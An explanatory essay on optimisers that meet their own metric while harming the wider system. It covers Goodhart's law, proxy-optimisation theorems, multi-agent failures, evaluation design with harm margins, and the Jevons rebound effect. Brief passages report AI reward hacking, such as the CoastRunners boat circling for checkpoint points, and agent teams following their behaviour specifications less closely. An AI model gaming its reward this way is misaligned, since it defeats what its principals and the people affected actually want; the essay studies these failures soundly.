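# When an Optimiser Meets Its Own Target and the Wider System Gets Worse: How to Detect and Judge It

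## Local success and system outcome: the terms and the pattern

A spectator who stands up at a football stadium sees the pitch better. The people behind can no longer see, so they stand too, and after a minute everyone in the stand is on their feet. They see no better than when they were all sitting, and now their legs are tired. Yet no spectator made a mistake, because standing gave each of them the best view, given what their neighbours were doing.

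The Harvard Crimson's *Progress on Tiptoe* (1977), a review of Fred Hirsch's book *Social Limits to Growth*, describes a circus crowd in which one man rises on tiptoe and soon everyone does. Once everyone is on tiptoe, no one has a better view. Tools built to improve a number can also make the wider system worse. An efficiency programme can raise total energy use, a routing app can congest a city, and pricing software can raise the price every buyer pays, although each tool improves the number it was built to improve.

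### Terms

An *optimiser* is a person, program, model or organisation that selects actions because they score well on a metric. Its *target metric* is the quantity it is built or told to improve, such as one driver's travel time. The *principal* is the person or firm on whose behalf it acts. A spectator in the stand is both optimiser and principal. When a driver uses a routing app, the app is the optimiser and the driver is the principal.

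A *system outcome* is a quantity that covers everyone affected, such as total travel time in a city. *Divergence* means that the target metric improves while the optimiser makes the system outcome worse. An *externality* is a cost or benefit that falls on people who took no part in the decision, such as the blocked view for people sitting behind someone who stands up.

An *equilibrium* is a state in which no participant gains by changing only its own action. A *counterfactual* is what would have happened without the optimiser, or with a different one. The "because of" in the definition of divergence is a claim about a counterfactual, and a before-and-after comparison does not establish that claim.

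### A small model of the stand

Suppose there are $n$ agents. Agent $i$ chooses an action $a_i$, and the others choose $a_{\text{others}}$. Agent $i$'s target metric, $m_i(a_i, a_{\text{others}})$, depends on both. The system outcome is $W(a)$, where $a$ lists all the agents' actions. Higher is better for $m_i$ and $W$, so a travel time or an energy bill enters with a minus sign.

For the stadium, let $a_i = 1$ mean standing and $a_i = 0$ sitting, and let $x$ be the share of the other spectators who are on their feet. Then write

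$$m_i = 3(a_i - x) - a_i.$$

The first term represents the view, which depends only on standing higher than the rest, and the second represents tired legs. The numbers are arbitrary. Let $W$ be the sum of all the $m_i$.

With everyone seated, every $m_i$ is 0. When one person stands, they gain 2 and the others lose 3 between them, so $W$ falls by 1. Standing gains a person 2 whatever $x$ is, so the others stand too, one after another, and each lowers $W$ by another 1. In a crowd of 1,000, $W$ ends at −1,000. An analyst who measured one spectator's gain of 2 from standing and multiplied it by the size of the crowd would have forecast +2,000. Logicians call this mistake the fallacy of composition, which means inferring that what holds for a part holds for the whole.

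The standing crowd is an equilibrium, since anyone who sits down alone drops from −1 to −3. Each spectator is 2 better off than if they sat while the others stood, but 1 worse off than if everyone sat. Both figures are correct, so anyone judging whether standing "worked" must choose which counterfactual to use. If the crowd would have stood up for a penalty kick anyway, the first person to stand caused almost none of the loss.

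Nothing here hangs on the example. Let agent $i$ switch from $a_i$ to $a_i'$, and let the others then move from $a_{\text{others}}$ to $a'_{\text{others}}$, because they respond or because they copy. The change in the system outcome is

$$\Delta W = \left[W(a_i', a_{\text{others}}) - W(a_i, a_{\text{others}})\right] + \left[W(a_i', a'_{\text{others}}) - W(a_i', a_{\text{others}})\right].$$

The first bracket is the effect of the optimiser's change while the others hold still, and the second is the effect of their reaction. The optimiser's success guarantees only that $m_i(a_i', a_{\text{others}})$ is greater than $m_i(a_i, a_{\text{others}})$. When $W$ is the sum of everybody's metrics, that gain is one part of the first bracket, alongside the externality, and it puts no limit on the second bracket. $\Delta W$ can therefore be positive or negative. Someone who buys a telephone may gain 2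 on their own metric, as the spectator did, while the people who can now call them gain 3 between them, so $W$ rises by 5.

### Three gaps

An optimiser can disappoint people in three places, and each calls for a different repair.

The *specification gap* lies between the target metric and what the principal wants. Reward hacking belongs here: the optimiser finds a loophole in the metric and scores well without doing the job. In a well-known case, an AI agent playing the boat-racing game CoastRunners circled endlessly to collect checkpoint rewards and never finished the race. Goodhart's law belongs here too, at least as AI researchers use it. *Embedded Agency* (2019) traces it to a remark the economist Charles Goodhart made in 1975: a pattern found in past data usually breaks down "once pressure is placed upon it for control purposes". It also lists four mechanisms from earlier work by David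 Manheim and Scott Garrabrant:

- Regressional: the metric and the goal correlate imperfectly, as when a coach picks basketball players by height alone.
- Extremal: optimisation pushes into a range where the old correlation no longer exists.
- Causal: acting on the metric breaks the causal link that made it a useful sign of the goal.
- Adversarial: another party exploits the fact that someone is optimising the metric.

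The *social gap* lies between the principal and the other people affected. *Aligned with Whom?* (Korinek and Balwit, 2022) separates "direct alignment", where an AI system pursues its operator's goals whatever it does to third parties, from "social alignment", which includes the welfare of everyone the system affects. In one example, Mark builds a recommendation model to maximise engagement on a social network, learns that it sharply increases political polarisation, and continues anyway. The failure is social because the system achieved its goal. If Mark had minded the polarisation, the same behaviour would have revealed a specification gap. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) similarly asks whether a system is aligned enough, for whom, and at what cost.

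Unwanted side effects can fall into either gap. AI safety researchers use the term for harm that follows when designers leave out a feature that seemed irrelevant but turns out to matter. The metric was incomplete if the feature matters to the principal, but it may have been exactly what the principal wanted if the feature matters only to the neighbours.

The *scale gap* lies between one deployment and many. It depends on the *adoption rate*, the share of a population that uses the optimiser or follows its advice. Here the people harmed may be the principals themselves, as in the stand. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that an individual system can fit its specification perfectly and still take part in harmful collective dynamics. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (2026) puts it more bluntly: "Alignment does not compose." Shen, Zhu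 and colleagues (2026) provide some experimental support in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, which found that teams of AI agents met business goals better than single agents did but followed their behaviour specifications less closely.

Congestion, rebound and price cascades can all occur with no specification gap. A driver wants a short trip and the app finds one, a household wants cheaper heat and gets it, and a seller wants profit and the software delivers it. A better description of what the principal wants would change none of these results, because the metric already matches it. This is the main reason to distinguish the gaps. Most technical work on bad metrics is about the specification gap, and a reader who applies its conclusions to a congested city will mistakenly blame the metric for misstating what drivers want.

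### Metrics that leave something out

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a person who cares about $L$ attributes of the world and a robot whose metric covers only $J$ of them, with $J$ smaller than $L$. The person's utility and a cost function both rise with every attribute. The cost must stay under a fixed limit, so more of one attribute eventually means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum value. The paper's central result depends on this scarcity, as does much of what follows about roads and energy.

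Their first theorem is that if the optimisation settles, it settles with every omitted attribute at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above that value, the robot could lower it slightly and spend the freed resources on an attribute that the metric counts. This would raise the metric, so the optimisation could not have settled. The robot doesn't need to be hostile to do this. It lowers the omitted attributes because resources are limited, and without that limit it would have no reason to touch them.

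The second theorem gives the conditions for serious harm. Roughly, if pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and if the minimum value of an omitted attribute is low enough, then optimising any incomplete metric by any method eventually drives true utility below any given level.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the pattern with a content recommender whose utility is the sum of four attributes: advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. The squares of the four values can add up to at most 100. An even split gives 5 to each, for a utility of 20. If the metric counts only the first two and the others drop to zero, the first two reach about 7.1 each and utility falls to about 14.1. In their simulation, whichever pair of attributes the metric contained, true utility rose at first, levelled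 off and then fell, so an early test would have looked like success.

Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the second theorem establishes harm only if the floors are low, and they may not be. Take two attributes, $x$ and $y$, with true utility $x + y$, floors at zero and the limit $2^x + 2^y \le 20$. Maximising $x$ alone ends near $x = 4.25$, $y = 0$, with a utility of about 4.25. That is a loss for someone who started at (3, 3), where utility was 6, but a small gain for someone who started at (2, 2), where it was 4. Neth also objects that the theorem's condition excludes any utility function with a lower bound, although proxy optimisation can plainly go wrong with such functions too. The simpler replacement condition requires that some omitted attribute is above its minimum today, and that any state in which it hit the minimum would be worse than today. This condition is easier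 to check against a real case, and it takes the starting point into account.

Even a metric that includes everything people value can lead to bad outcomes if it trades those things off at the wrong rates. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a restaurant agent that counts both meals served and customer satisfaction, but can still end up sacrificing satisfaction entirely for volume. Cross and colleagues prove that such metrics exist, but state that they have not shown them to be likely.

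How likely optimising a metric is to harm the goal depends on how the discrepancy between the two is distributed, which is usually hard to observe. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguished a weak Goodhart's law, under which pushing the metric further is useless for the goal, from a strong one, under which it is harmful. They proved that which one applies depends on the tail of the discrepancy's distribution, meaning how often metric and goal lie very far apart. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, allowed the discrepancy to depend on the goal. When goal and discrepancy both follow a bell curve and the goal varies more, the expected goal keeps rising with the metric. If they are also independent and the goal has three times the variance, it rises by about three quarters of a point for each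 point on the metric. In another example, the discrepancy is heavy-tailed and tends to be large where the goal is small, and the expected goal shrinks towards zero, its minimum, as the metric rises.

In *Take Goodhart Seriously*, Maier, Maier and David (2025) draw a more pessimistic conclusion from the same mathematics. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assumed that the robot really does maximise its metric. Maier and colleagues argue that a trained model almost never does, because it cannot represent the ideal solution exactly, it learns from limited data, and training stops short of the best fit. An evaluator therefore also needs to check whether the target metric improved. They also argue that nobody can locate in advance the point at which further optimisation turns harmful, because nobody can write down the true goal, and they call for a limit on how far developers optimise general-purpose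 AI. That call depends on the judgement that the error in such systems can grow along many dimensions that nobody monitors. This seems reasonable for a model meant to satisfy human preferences in general, but much less so for a metric like minutes of travel time.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) write in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that most recorded reward hacking is benign. But they argue that, under conditions they specify, a sufficiently capable agent with a fixed, outcome-based objective tends towards catastrophe, and that limiting its capability by the right amount produces valuable results.

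All of these models describe one optimiser in a world that does not optimise in response. Neth lists strategic interaction among the framework's omissions. Maier and colleagues mention that a deployed model changes the behaviour it learns from, as a recommender changes its users' habits, but they do not pursue the point. In the notation above, they hold $a_{\text{others}}$ fixed.

### Failures that need several optimisers

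*Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (Manheim, 2019) describes five kinds of failure that can arise when other agents also act. Three involve an opponent who exploits the victim's model of the world, feeds the victim false or filtered data, or takes control of the system the victim runs on. The other two can occur without ill will and are the ones that matter here.

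Manheim describes a failure he calls accidental steering. Each agent can shift a shared quantity by less than a critical amount, but together they shift it by more, and beyond that point the relation between metric and goal reverses. He gives the example of overfishing, where each group watches its own local catch but the stock collapses at a threshold that applies to all the regions together. If a stock can lose 12 units a year and five fleets take 3 each, the total catch of 15 is too high, but no fleet can see this from its own records.

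His other case is coordination failure, in which agents clash although their goals are compatible. Suppose that agents bid for a fixed resource and each receives a share in proportion to its bid. If they all double their bids, every share stays the same, but they have less money left to put the resource to use. As in the stadium example, everyone does more and nobody gains. Manheim gives the example of scientists whose work on grant applications takes up the effort that the grants were meant to support.

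His definition of a multi-agent failure is narrower than divergence, because it requires that others' actions worsen an agent's own outcome. Spectators and fishing fleets meet this definition, but sellers whose software raises prices for everyone may not, since they can all profit at the buyers' expense. A test that checks only whether the optimisers were harmed would miss the harm to buyers.

The usual remedy is to make each optimiser optimise less hard, for instance by having it pick at random among its better options. This can prevent accidental overoptimisation by a single agent, but Manheim judged it ineffective against systemic failures that come from interaction. If he is right, the limit that Maier and colleagues propose would not close the scale gap.

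In 2019 the argument rested on toy models and a handful of anecdotes, and Manheim himself described the failures so far as minimally disruptive. Simulations with AI agents have since added some evidence. In one simulation, *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports that agents competing for a limited supply of computing power overloaded the system when told to put the quality of their own task first. The system ran more efficiently when they were told to put its rules first or to combine the two aims, but neither approach produced the best achievable result, in which the system never has to throttle requests. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) describes a similar pattern in a shared energy reserve, where each withdrawal serves one agent's current demand but many withdrawals together reduce later service for the group. The paper attributes the failure to the cumulative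 effect on the reserve, so inspecting any single withdrawal would miss it.

### How the others move

Local success can lead to a worse system outcome because of how the rest of the system reacts, and this happens in three main ways. First, the optimiser makes something cheaper or easier, and people use so much more of it that total resource use rises, as when an efficiency gain increases energy use. Second, many people follow advice that would be good for any one of them and crowd into the same limited space, as when an app sends a stream of drivers down one side street. Third, each optimiser takes the others' outputs as its inputs, as when pricing algorithms push one another's prices up.

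## Writing the success criterion before the test

In all three cases the optimiser's own numbers look good, so an evaluator needs a second measure that covers everyone affected. Many such measures exist, and an evaluator who chooses after seeing the results can usually find one that supports the verdict they already favour. Choosing beforehand prevents this and also guards against blaming an optimiser for what nobody could have foreseen.

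Suppose a delivery firm installs a dispatcher, a program that assigns parcels to vans and picks their routes. The dispatcher's target metric is the share of deliveries that arrive late. Before the trial starts, the evaluator should write down the system outcome, the boundary, the time horizon, the counterfactual and the *harm margin*, which is the largest worsening of the system outcome that the evaluator will accept.

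### The system outcome

The plainest choice is a sum over everyone affected, or an average. In the UK government's *Green Book* (2026), the guidance that departments must follow when they propose significant public spending, appraisers put a money value on costs and benefits to UK society where they can, and subtract one from the other. A sum treats everyone's minute or pound alike, and it lets a large gain for many people outweigh a small loss for a few. It can also conceal a group that loses. Suppose the dispatcher's vans leave the main roads of two districts and cut through a third:

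| District | Trips a day | Average trip before (min) | Average trip after (min) | Change (min) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 40,000 | 30 | 28 | −2 |
| Centre | 40,000 | 24 | 23 | −1 |
| South | 20,000 | 20 | 23 | +3 |
| City | 100,000 | 25.6 | 25.0 | −0.6 |

The city's average trip gets shorter, although a fifth of all trips take three minutes longer.

A weighted sum can correct for this by counting some people's losses more heavily. North and Centre together save 120,000 minutes a day and South loses 60,000, so the verdict reverses once a minute in South counts more than twice as much as a minute elsewhere. The Green Book calls this tipping point a switching value. An evaluator who can't defend any particular weight can still report the switching value and let readers judge whether they would weight South's losses that heavily. According to Civil Service World's *Shorter, better, fairer,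 stronger*, the new edition of the Green Book more strongly encourages appraisers to use such weights where they are relevant.

Weights by district work only if the evaluator guesses in advance which groups might lose. Saint-Jacques, Sepehri and colleagues (2020), in *Fairness through Experimentation*, avoided this at LinkedIn by using the Atkinson index, a measure of inequality that economists apply to incomes. For $n$ users with amounts $x_i$ of something good, such as visits to the site, it is

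$$A_\epsilon = 1 - \frac{\left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i^{\,1-\epsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\epsilon)}}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i x_i}.$$

The index is 0 when everyone has the same amount, and a higher $\epsilon$ means a stronger dislike of inequality. Multiplying the total by $1 - A_\epsilon$ gives the equally shared total that the evaluator would find just as good. Suppose ten users each visit once a day. One change doubles everybody's visits, for a total of 20. Another also brings the total to 20, but four users rise to 4.4 visits and six fall to 0.4. With $\epsilon = 0.5$, the index for the second change is about 0.26, so its total counts as 14.8, which is well below 20 but still above the original 10. A weighted sum therefore reduces the problem of hidden losers, but it can still rate a change as an improvement when six users in ten have lost more than half their visits.

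To set $\epsilon$, Saint-Jacques and colleagues asked people how many visits they would give up to make the distribution more even. They then applied the index to thousands of LinkedIn experiments and found that changes with no effect on the average often helped some users and hurt others. The company cancelled one promotion that did no harm on average elsewhere on the site but made engagement more unequal. The index can raise false alarms, because it also rises when everyone gains but the heaviest users gain most.

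A stricter rule is that nobody may end up worse off. It needs no weights and protects small groups, but almost any change in a city delays somebody, so the rule would block nearly every change, including removing a harmful optimiser. The rule also can't be verified for individuals, because nobody can observe the same person's day both with and without the dispatcher.

Hard limits on particular harms are easier to apply. A limit of two extra minutes for any district would reject the plan in the table. An absolute limit of 30 minutes would pass it, since trips in South rise only to 23. Limits suit harms that people refuse to accept in exchange for other benefits, such as injuries or slow ambulances, but each one makes it harder for a harmless change to pass. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, analyse this problem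 for Spotify's A/B tests, which give a new version to a random share of users. Suppose a harmless change has an 80% chance of passing each of ten independent safety tests. Its chance of passing all ten is $0.8^{10}$, or less than 11%. For an 80% chance of passing one success test and ten safety tests together, their correction requires roughly a 98% chance of passing each test, which takes a much larger trial.

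The unit of measurement also matters. Kuncheria, Walker and Macfarlane (2021), in *Socially-Aware Evaluation Framework for Transportation*, simulated traffic in four Californian cities under three routing plans: the fastest route for each driver, the lowest total travel time, and the lowest total fuel use. In San Jose, switching from the first plan to the second raised residential streets' share of all miles driven from 4% to 5%, but cut the delay on those streets from 62 hours to 41. An evaluator would therefore report a gain for residential streets when measuring delay, which affects drivers, but a loss when counting passing cars, which expose residents to noise and risk.

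### Who and what lies inside the boundary

If the boundary is too narrow, an optimiser can move harm to places the figures don't cover. Under the fuel-saving plan in San Jose, estimated highway accidents fell sharply because traffic had moved to local roads, where the indicator did not count accidents. Kuncheria and colleagues point this out and intend to add an estimate for urban streets. A narrow boundary can also make the target and the wider system appear to diverge when they don't. Someone who looked only at miles driven on residential streets would conclude that the time-minimising plan had harmed San Jose, although total miles and total delay both fell.

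A very wide boundary can hide local harm. If a district accounts for 4% of a city's delay and its delay rises by 10%, the citywide figure rises by only 0.4%, which is hard to distinguish from ordinary daily variation. A wide boundary therefore works best alongside separate figures for the places where the evaluator expects trouble.

The UK government's boundary includes all UK residents. Appraisers of a local project must consider effects on other parts of the country, but they can decide whether those effects are significant enough to include. The boundary also determines how transfers of money count. A fine costs the payer exactly what the recipient gains, so the two cancel when everyone is included. Much the same is true of an overcharge. If pricing software takes £5 more from each buyer and they all keep buying, there is no net loss when the boundary includes the sellers, but a loss of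 £5 per buyer when it includes only the buyers. To address this, the Green Book requires a separate account of who gains and who loses from transfers.

Several published frameworks help identify the people whom an optimiser's designers forget. *Rethinking Optimization* (Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum, 2025), a position paper, gives the example of a company that assigns its staff time slots at the water cooler. Waiting times fall, but so does the casual conversation that helped people work together. The paper argues for listing everyone outside the decision, recording the harm or benefit to each, and then choosing the level at which to address it: the operation itself, regulation, live monitoring or long-term planning. Kuncheria and colleagues offer a more concrete list of 23 indicators covering neighbourhoods, safety, mobility, equity and the environment. They calculated 15 of them,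 all on simulated traffic.

Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, went further and tried their framework on two working systems, a document-tagging tool at a private firm and a housing allocation tool at a public agency. Under the framework, outside assessors interview everyone from an organisation's leaders to the communities that the system affects, and score both how the organisation built the system and the outcomes. The team also interviewed six experts, and describes the results as early evidence that the framework is usable and finds real problems. They do not claim that a better process causes better outcomes, and say that establishing this would take long studies across many fields. For now, these frameworks are useful checklists, but completing one is weak evidence that an optimiser does no harm.

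### The time horizon

Results from the dispatcher's first week can understate or overstate the harm. Other drivers have not yet reacted to the vans, so a short test can miss most of the harm. The firm's own drivers are still learning the new routes, so the test can also record confusion that would have passed within a month. In simulations like Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's, true utility rose before it fell, which is another reason to keep measuring after the first good result.

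A sensible horizon covers the slowest reaction that could plausibly change the verdict. Drivers change routes within days, but households replace boilers over many years. The UK government uses horizons of 60 years for infrastructure, 30 for refurbishing buildings, and 10 for regulations and most other proposals. Ten years is a long time for software with monthly updates, and a longer test makes it harder to say what would have happened without the optimiser.

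Long horizons also require a discount rate, which gives later costs and benefits less weight. The standard British rate is 3.5% a year for the first 30 years, but 1.5% for effects on life and health. A harm of £2 million in year 30 counts as about £0.71 million at the first rate and £1.28 million at the second. If the gain today is £1 million, the result is a success at 3.5% and a failure at 1.5%. The UK government's *Forthcoming change* (2026), a notice about transport appraisal, reports that the new Green Book advises an extra test of how much the result depends on the discount rate.

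### The counterfactual

Suppose citywide delay would be 100 units a day with no dispatcher, 106 with the firm's old dispatcher, 104 with the new one, and 90 if a planner coordinated every vehicle perfectly. Depending on the question, the new dispatcher can correctly be described as 4% worse than none, about 2% better than the old one, or 14 units short of the best achievable result.

The comparison with no optimiser shows whether the tool does harm at all, which a city needs to know when deciding whether to allow dispatchers. But "no optimiser" is easy to misdescribe. The UK government warns that business as usual "does not mean doing nothing", because people go on pursuing their aims by other means. Without the dispatcher, the firm would still send out vans, perhaps using a human planner or a rival's software. An evaluator who assumes empty streets will therefore blame the dispatcher for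 traffic that would have been there anyway. The dispatcher will look too good if the evaluator assumes an alternative worse than the likely one.

The firm can decide whether to install an update by comparing it with the previous optimiser. This comparison is usually the easiest to run, since both versions exist, but it can miss a slow decline. If ten successive updates each raise delay by 0.4%, each looks harmless compared with the last, but together they raise it by about 4.1%. An evaluator who relies on this comparison should therefore also compare against a fixed baseline from time to time.

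The best coordinated solution shows how much coordination could improve the outcome. In San Jose, the figures that Kuncheria and colleagues report imply roughly 10,700 hours of daily delay when each driver takes the fastest route and about 5,600 under the plan that minimises total travel time. That gap might justify a road charge or a shared routing system. It does not show that navigation apps caused the extra 5,100 hours, because drivers with paper maps would also have fallen short of the coordinated plan. A test that used the best solution as its pass mark would wrongly find a divergence in almost every city.

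Medical regulators face a similar choice between comparing a new drug with a placebo and comparing it with an existing treatment. The European Medicines Agency's *Guideline on non-inferiority and equivalence comparisons in clinical trials* (2025 consultation draft) describes a trial with all three groups as scientifically the best way to learn both whether a drug works and how it compares with the existing treatment. Such trials are often hard to justify because some patients go without a treatment that doctors know is effective. Switching off a dispatcher in some areas usually raises fewer ethical concerns, so an evaluator has less reason to leave out the group with no optimiser.

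### The harm margin

A finite test can show that any harm from an optimiser is probably smaller than a stated amount, called the harm margin, but it cannot prove that there is no harm. Under the drug regulators' method, researchers decide before the trial how much worse than the existing treatment the new one may be. Afterwards they calculate a 95% confidence interval, which is roughly the range of effects that are plausible given the data. The treatment passes only if the whole interval lies on the safe side of the margin.

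The margin should come from what the affected people can reasonably accept. In a city with 100,000 hours of traffic delay a day, a margin of 0.5% permits 500 extra hours, and the evaluator should be willing to defend that figure to the people who will be delayed. The European Medicines Agency warns against two ways of setting a margin that a dispatcher's vendor will also be tempted to use. The first is to choose "an arbitrary achievable margin" because the trial is too small to meet a stricter one. The second is to widen the margin because the new treatment is likely to have other advantages. Researchers may demonstrate those advantages and weigh them later, but may not assume them while setting the margin.

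Careless testing is more dangerous when the aim is to show safety than when it is to show improvement. If half the van drivers ignore the dispatcher, the measured difference between the two groups shrinks towards zero. This makes a real improvement harder to show, but it can also make harmful advice look safe. The evaluator therefore needs evidence that the test could have detected harm, such as records showing that drivers followed the advice.

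A margin set for one firm can also be too loose when many firms install dispatchers. If twenty firms do so and each dispatcher adds 0.5% to citywide delay, each passes, but total delay rises by about 10% even if the effects only add up. If the evaluator expects wide adoption, the margin should apply to all the dispatchers together.

### A gate or a trade-off

The evaluator still has to combine the local result with the system result. Under a *gate*, local success counts only if the harm stays within the margin. Under a *trade-off*, the evaluator calculates one score, such as gain − $\lambda$ × harm, where $\lambda$ is the weight on harm, and calls a positive score a success.

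Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue for gates in the training of neural networks, and most of their argument applies here. Outsiders can check a stated limit and see when someone relaxes it. Lowering a penalty weight also relaxes the requirement, but it can pass for routine tuning. The weight also doesn't show how much harm will result. In one of their tests, a model had to give a certain class an average probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 penalty weights, and none hit 70%. The average was between about 50% and 54% with 14 of the weights, and 75% or more with the other six. A method that adjusted the weight during training until the model met the limit succeeded with 15 of the 20 settings they tried.

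Some good options can never win under a fixed weight $\lambda$ on delay. Suppose plan A changes nothing, plan B cuts late deliveries by 4 percentage points and raises citywide delay by 0.4%, and plan C cuts them by 10 points and raises delay by 0.9%. Plan B beats A only if $\lambda$ is below 10, and beats C only if $\lambda$ is above 12, so no weight selects it. A gate that rejects any plan raising delay by more than 0.5% rules out C and leaves B as the best plan. Supporters of the trade-off can fairly reply that if $\lambda$ captures how much people mind the delay, then C or A is the right answer and B is a poor compromise. The example counts against weights only when 0.5% is a genuine limit. Ramirez and colleagues accept this, and recommend penalties for soft preferences and quantities with no clear threshold.

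The trade-off has other advantages over a gate. A gate can pass a harm of 0.49% and fail one of 0.51%, and it allows a life-saving service no more harm than a slightly faster food delivery. It also gives the optimiser no reason to reduce harm that is already within the margin.

Vendors can game both rules. They can get past a gate by arguing for a generous margin, splitting one harmful change into several small releases, or widening the boundary until the harm is a tiny percentage of the total. They can sway a trade-off by exaggerating the benefits or proposing the weights after seeing the results. Under a trade-off, a big enough private gain will also outweigh any amount of harm to someone else. The UK government similarly recommends against simple weighting and scoring because it lacks an objective basis and can make decisions less transparent.

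British appraisers first reject options that miss the objectives or other essential conditions, then compare the costs and benefits of the rest. Greenhouse gas emissions can count at either stage, as a required cut of 25% or as a cost in pounds. The same order seems right for most optimisers, with limits first on the harms that no benefit should offset, and then a weighted comparison of the remaining options.

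### The dispatcher's result

Suppose the dispatcher cuts the firm's late deliveries from 10% to 6%, by more than chance could explain. The margin allows a 0.5% rise in citywide delay. The estimated rise is 0.3%, with a 95% interval from −0.2% to 0.8%. (Obtaining such an estimate is difficult when the vans share roads with everyone else, and needs a special experimental design.)

The trial has shown local success but not system safety, because the interval extends past 0.5%. It has not shown a divergence either, since the data are also consistent with a slight fall in delay. The vendor could accurately announce that the trial found "no significant effect on traffic", because the interval includes zero, but a very small trial would nearly always allow the same announcement. Under the gate, the firm needs more data before a full release.

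A trade-off criterion would give a less certain answer. If the firm makes 20,000 deliveries a day, the dispatcher prevents 800 late ones. In the city with 100,000 hours of daily delay, it adds an estimated 300 hours of delay for other people, or about 22 minutes for each late delivery avoided. At the top of the interval, the figure is an hour. Someone willing to accept 30 minutes of other people's delay per late delivery avoided would approve the dispatcher on the central estimate but reject it on the worst plausible one.

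How much more data the firm needs depends on the true effect. The interval now extends 0.5 points either side of the estimate. If the estimate stays at 0.3%, that margin must shrink to less than 0.2 points, which takes just over six times the current data because precision grows with the square root of the sample size. Even then, if the true effect is 0.3%, the estimate would be too high to pass about half the time. Raising the chance of passing to 80% would take roughly thirteen times the current data.

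An interval from just above 0.1% to just below 0.5% lies wholly within the margin but also wholly above zero, so the trial would have shown that the dispatcher makes traffic worse, though by less than the margin. The dispatcher would pass under the margin rule alone but fail under the full rule that Schultzberg and colleagues describe at Spotify, which also blocks a release when any monitored metric has significantly deteriorated. The evaluator should decide before the trial whether a small but statistically significant harm is acceptable.

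## Efficiency gains that raise total use

In the 1860s many people in Britain feared that the country's coal would run out, and a common reply was that better engines and furnaces would make it last. In *The Coal Question* (1865), the economist William Stanley Jevons called this reply "wholly a confusion of ideas" and argued that using fuel more efficiently leads a country to burn more of it.

An industry's coal use is the number of works multiplied by the average amount each one burns. When blast furnaces need less coal for each ton of iron, profits rise and attract new capital. The price of iron falls, customers buy more, and investors build more furnaces. Jevons argued that the extra furnaces eventually burn more coal than the improvement saves. Every ironmaster has then improved the target metric, coal per ton of iron, while the system outcome, the nation's total coal use, has got worse.

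Jevons reported that Scottish ironworks cut their coal use per ton of iron to less than a third of its former level, and that their total coal consumption then rose tenfold. Output must therefore have grown more than thirtyfold. But this before-and-after comparison doesn't show that the improvement caused the rise in coal use, because railways and steamships were raising the demand for iron anyway. Without the improvement, a tenfold growth in output would have used just as much coal, so the improvement increased coal use only if output would otherwise have grown less than tenfold.

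Jevons's history of the steam engine is better evidence. Thomas Savery's early engine wasted so much heat that it was too expensive to use. Jevons wrote that "it consumed no coal, because its rate of consumption was too high". Newcomen, Smeaton and Watt made engines that needed far less fuel, and mines, factories and waterworks could then afford steam power. Few would have bought it at Savery's fuel cost, so here the efficiency gains clearly helped cause the growth.

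Jevons made an exception for homes, which burned about a third of the country's coal. He expected most of the coal saved there to be left for later generations. This makes sense if families want only so much heat, however cheap it gets, while more people buy iron as its price falls.

### From demand to rebound

The *rebound effect* is the part of an expected saving that is lost because greater efficiency leads to more use. Santetti (2025), in *The economy-wide rebound effect and U.S. business cycles*, describes two components. *Direct rebound* is extra use of the service that became cheaper, as when the owner of an efficient car drives further. *Indirect rebound* is extra energy use elsewhere, as when the owner spends the saved fuel money on a flight, or when higher demand for cars makes factories use more steel. *Economy-wide rebound* is the sum of both. In each case,

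$$\text{rebound} = 1 - \frac{\text{actual saving}}{\text{expected saving}}.$$

The expected saving is what an engineer would predict if everyone used the service as before. If new boilers should save 100 units of gas but save only 70, the rebound is 30%. At a rebound of 100%, nothing is saved. Above 100%, total use rises, and economists call this *backfire*.

The size of the direct rebound depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, $e$. When the price of a service falls by 1%, people use roughly $e$% more of it. Suppose that energy is the only cost of a service and that efficiency doubles. Each unit of service now needs half the energy, so its price halves. If $e$ is the same at every price, demand is proportional to $p^{-e}$, where $p$ is the price, and use of the service grows by a factor of $2^e$. Total energy use therefore changes by the factor

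$$\frac{1}{2} \times 2^{e} = 2^{e-1}.$$

With $e = 0.3$, people use 23% more of the service. Energy use falls by about 38% instead of the expected 50%, so the rebound is 23%. With $e = 1.2$, people use 2.3 times as much of the service. Energy use rises by 15%, and the rebound is 130%.

In this model, backfire occurs only when the elasticity is above 1, because use of the service must more than double to offset the halving of energy per unit and raise total energy use. At an elasticity of exactly 1, use doubles and total energy use does not change.

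Most services have costs besides energy, which raises the elasticity needed for backfire. Suppose fuel is a third of the cost of a journey, including the car and the driver's time. Doubling fuel efficiency then cuts the cost of the journey by only a sixth. Even with $e = 1.2$, people drive about 24% more and fuel use falls by 38%. Backfire would require an elasticity of about 3.8. Because time is part of the cost, faster roads can also attract extra driving.

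The model can also understate rebound, because it leaves out indirect effects and assumes that demand responds equally strongly at every price. Savery's engine shows that this assumption can be badly wrong, since demand for steam power was close to zero until the fuel cost fell far enough to make it worth buying.

### Estimates for homes, transport and whole economies

Most direct rebounds in homes and transport appear to be well below 100%. *AI adoption induces divergent net energy changes across economic sectors* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites a long-run estimate of about 32% for road transport. Kulmer and Seebauer (2019), surveyed by Santetti, simulated a 10% improvement in how efficiently Austrian households use fossil fuels. The direct rebound was 8–12%, but the economy-wide rebound was 65%. In that simulation, an evaluator who checked only the use of the improved services would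 have missed most of the lost saving.

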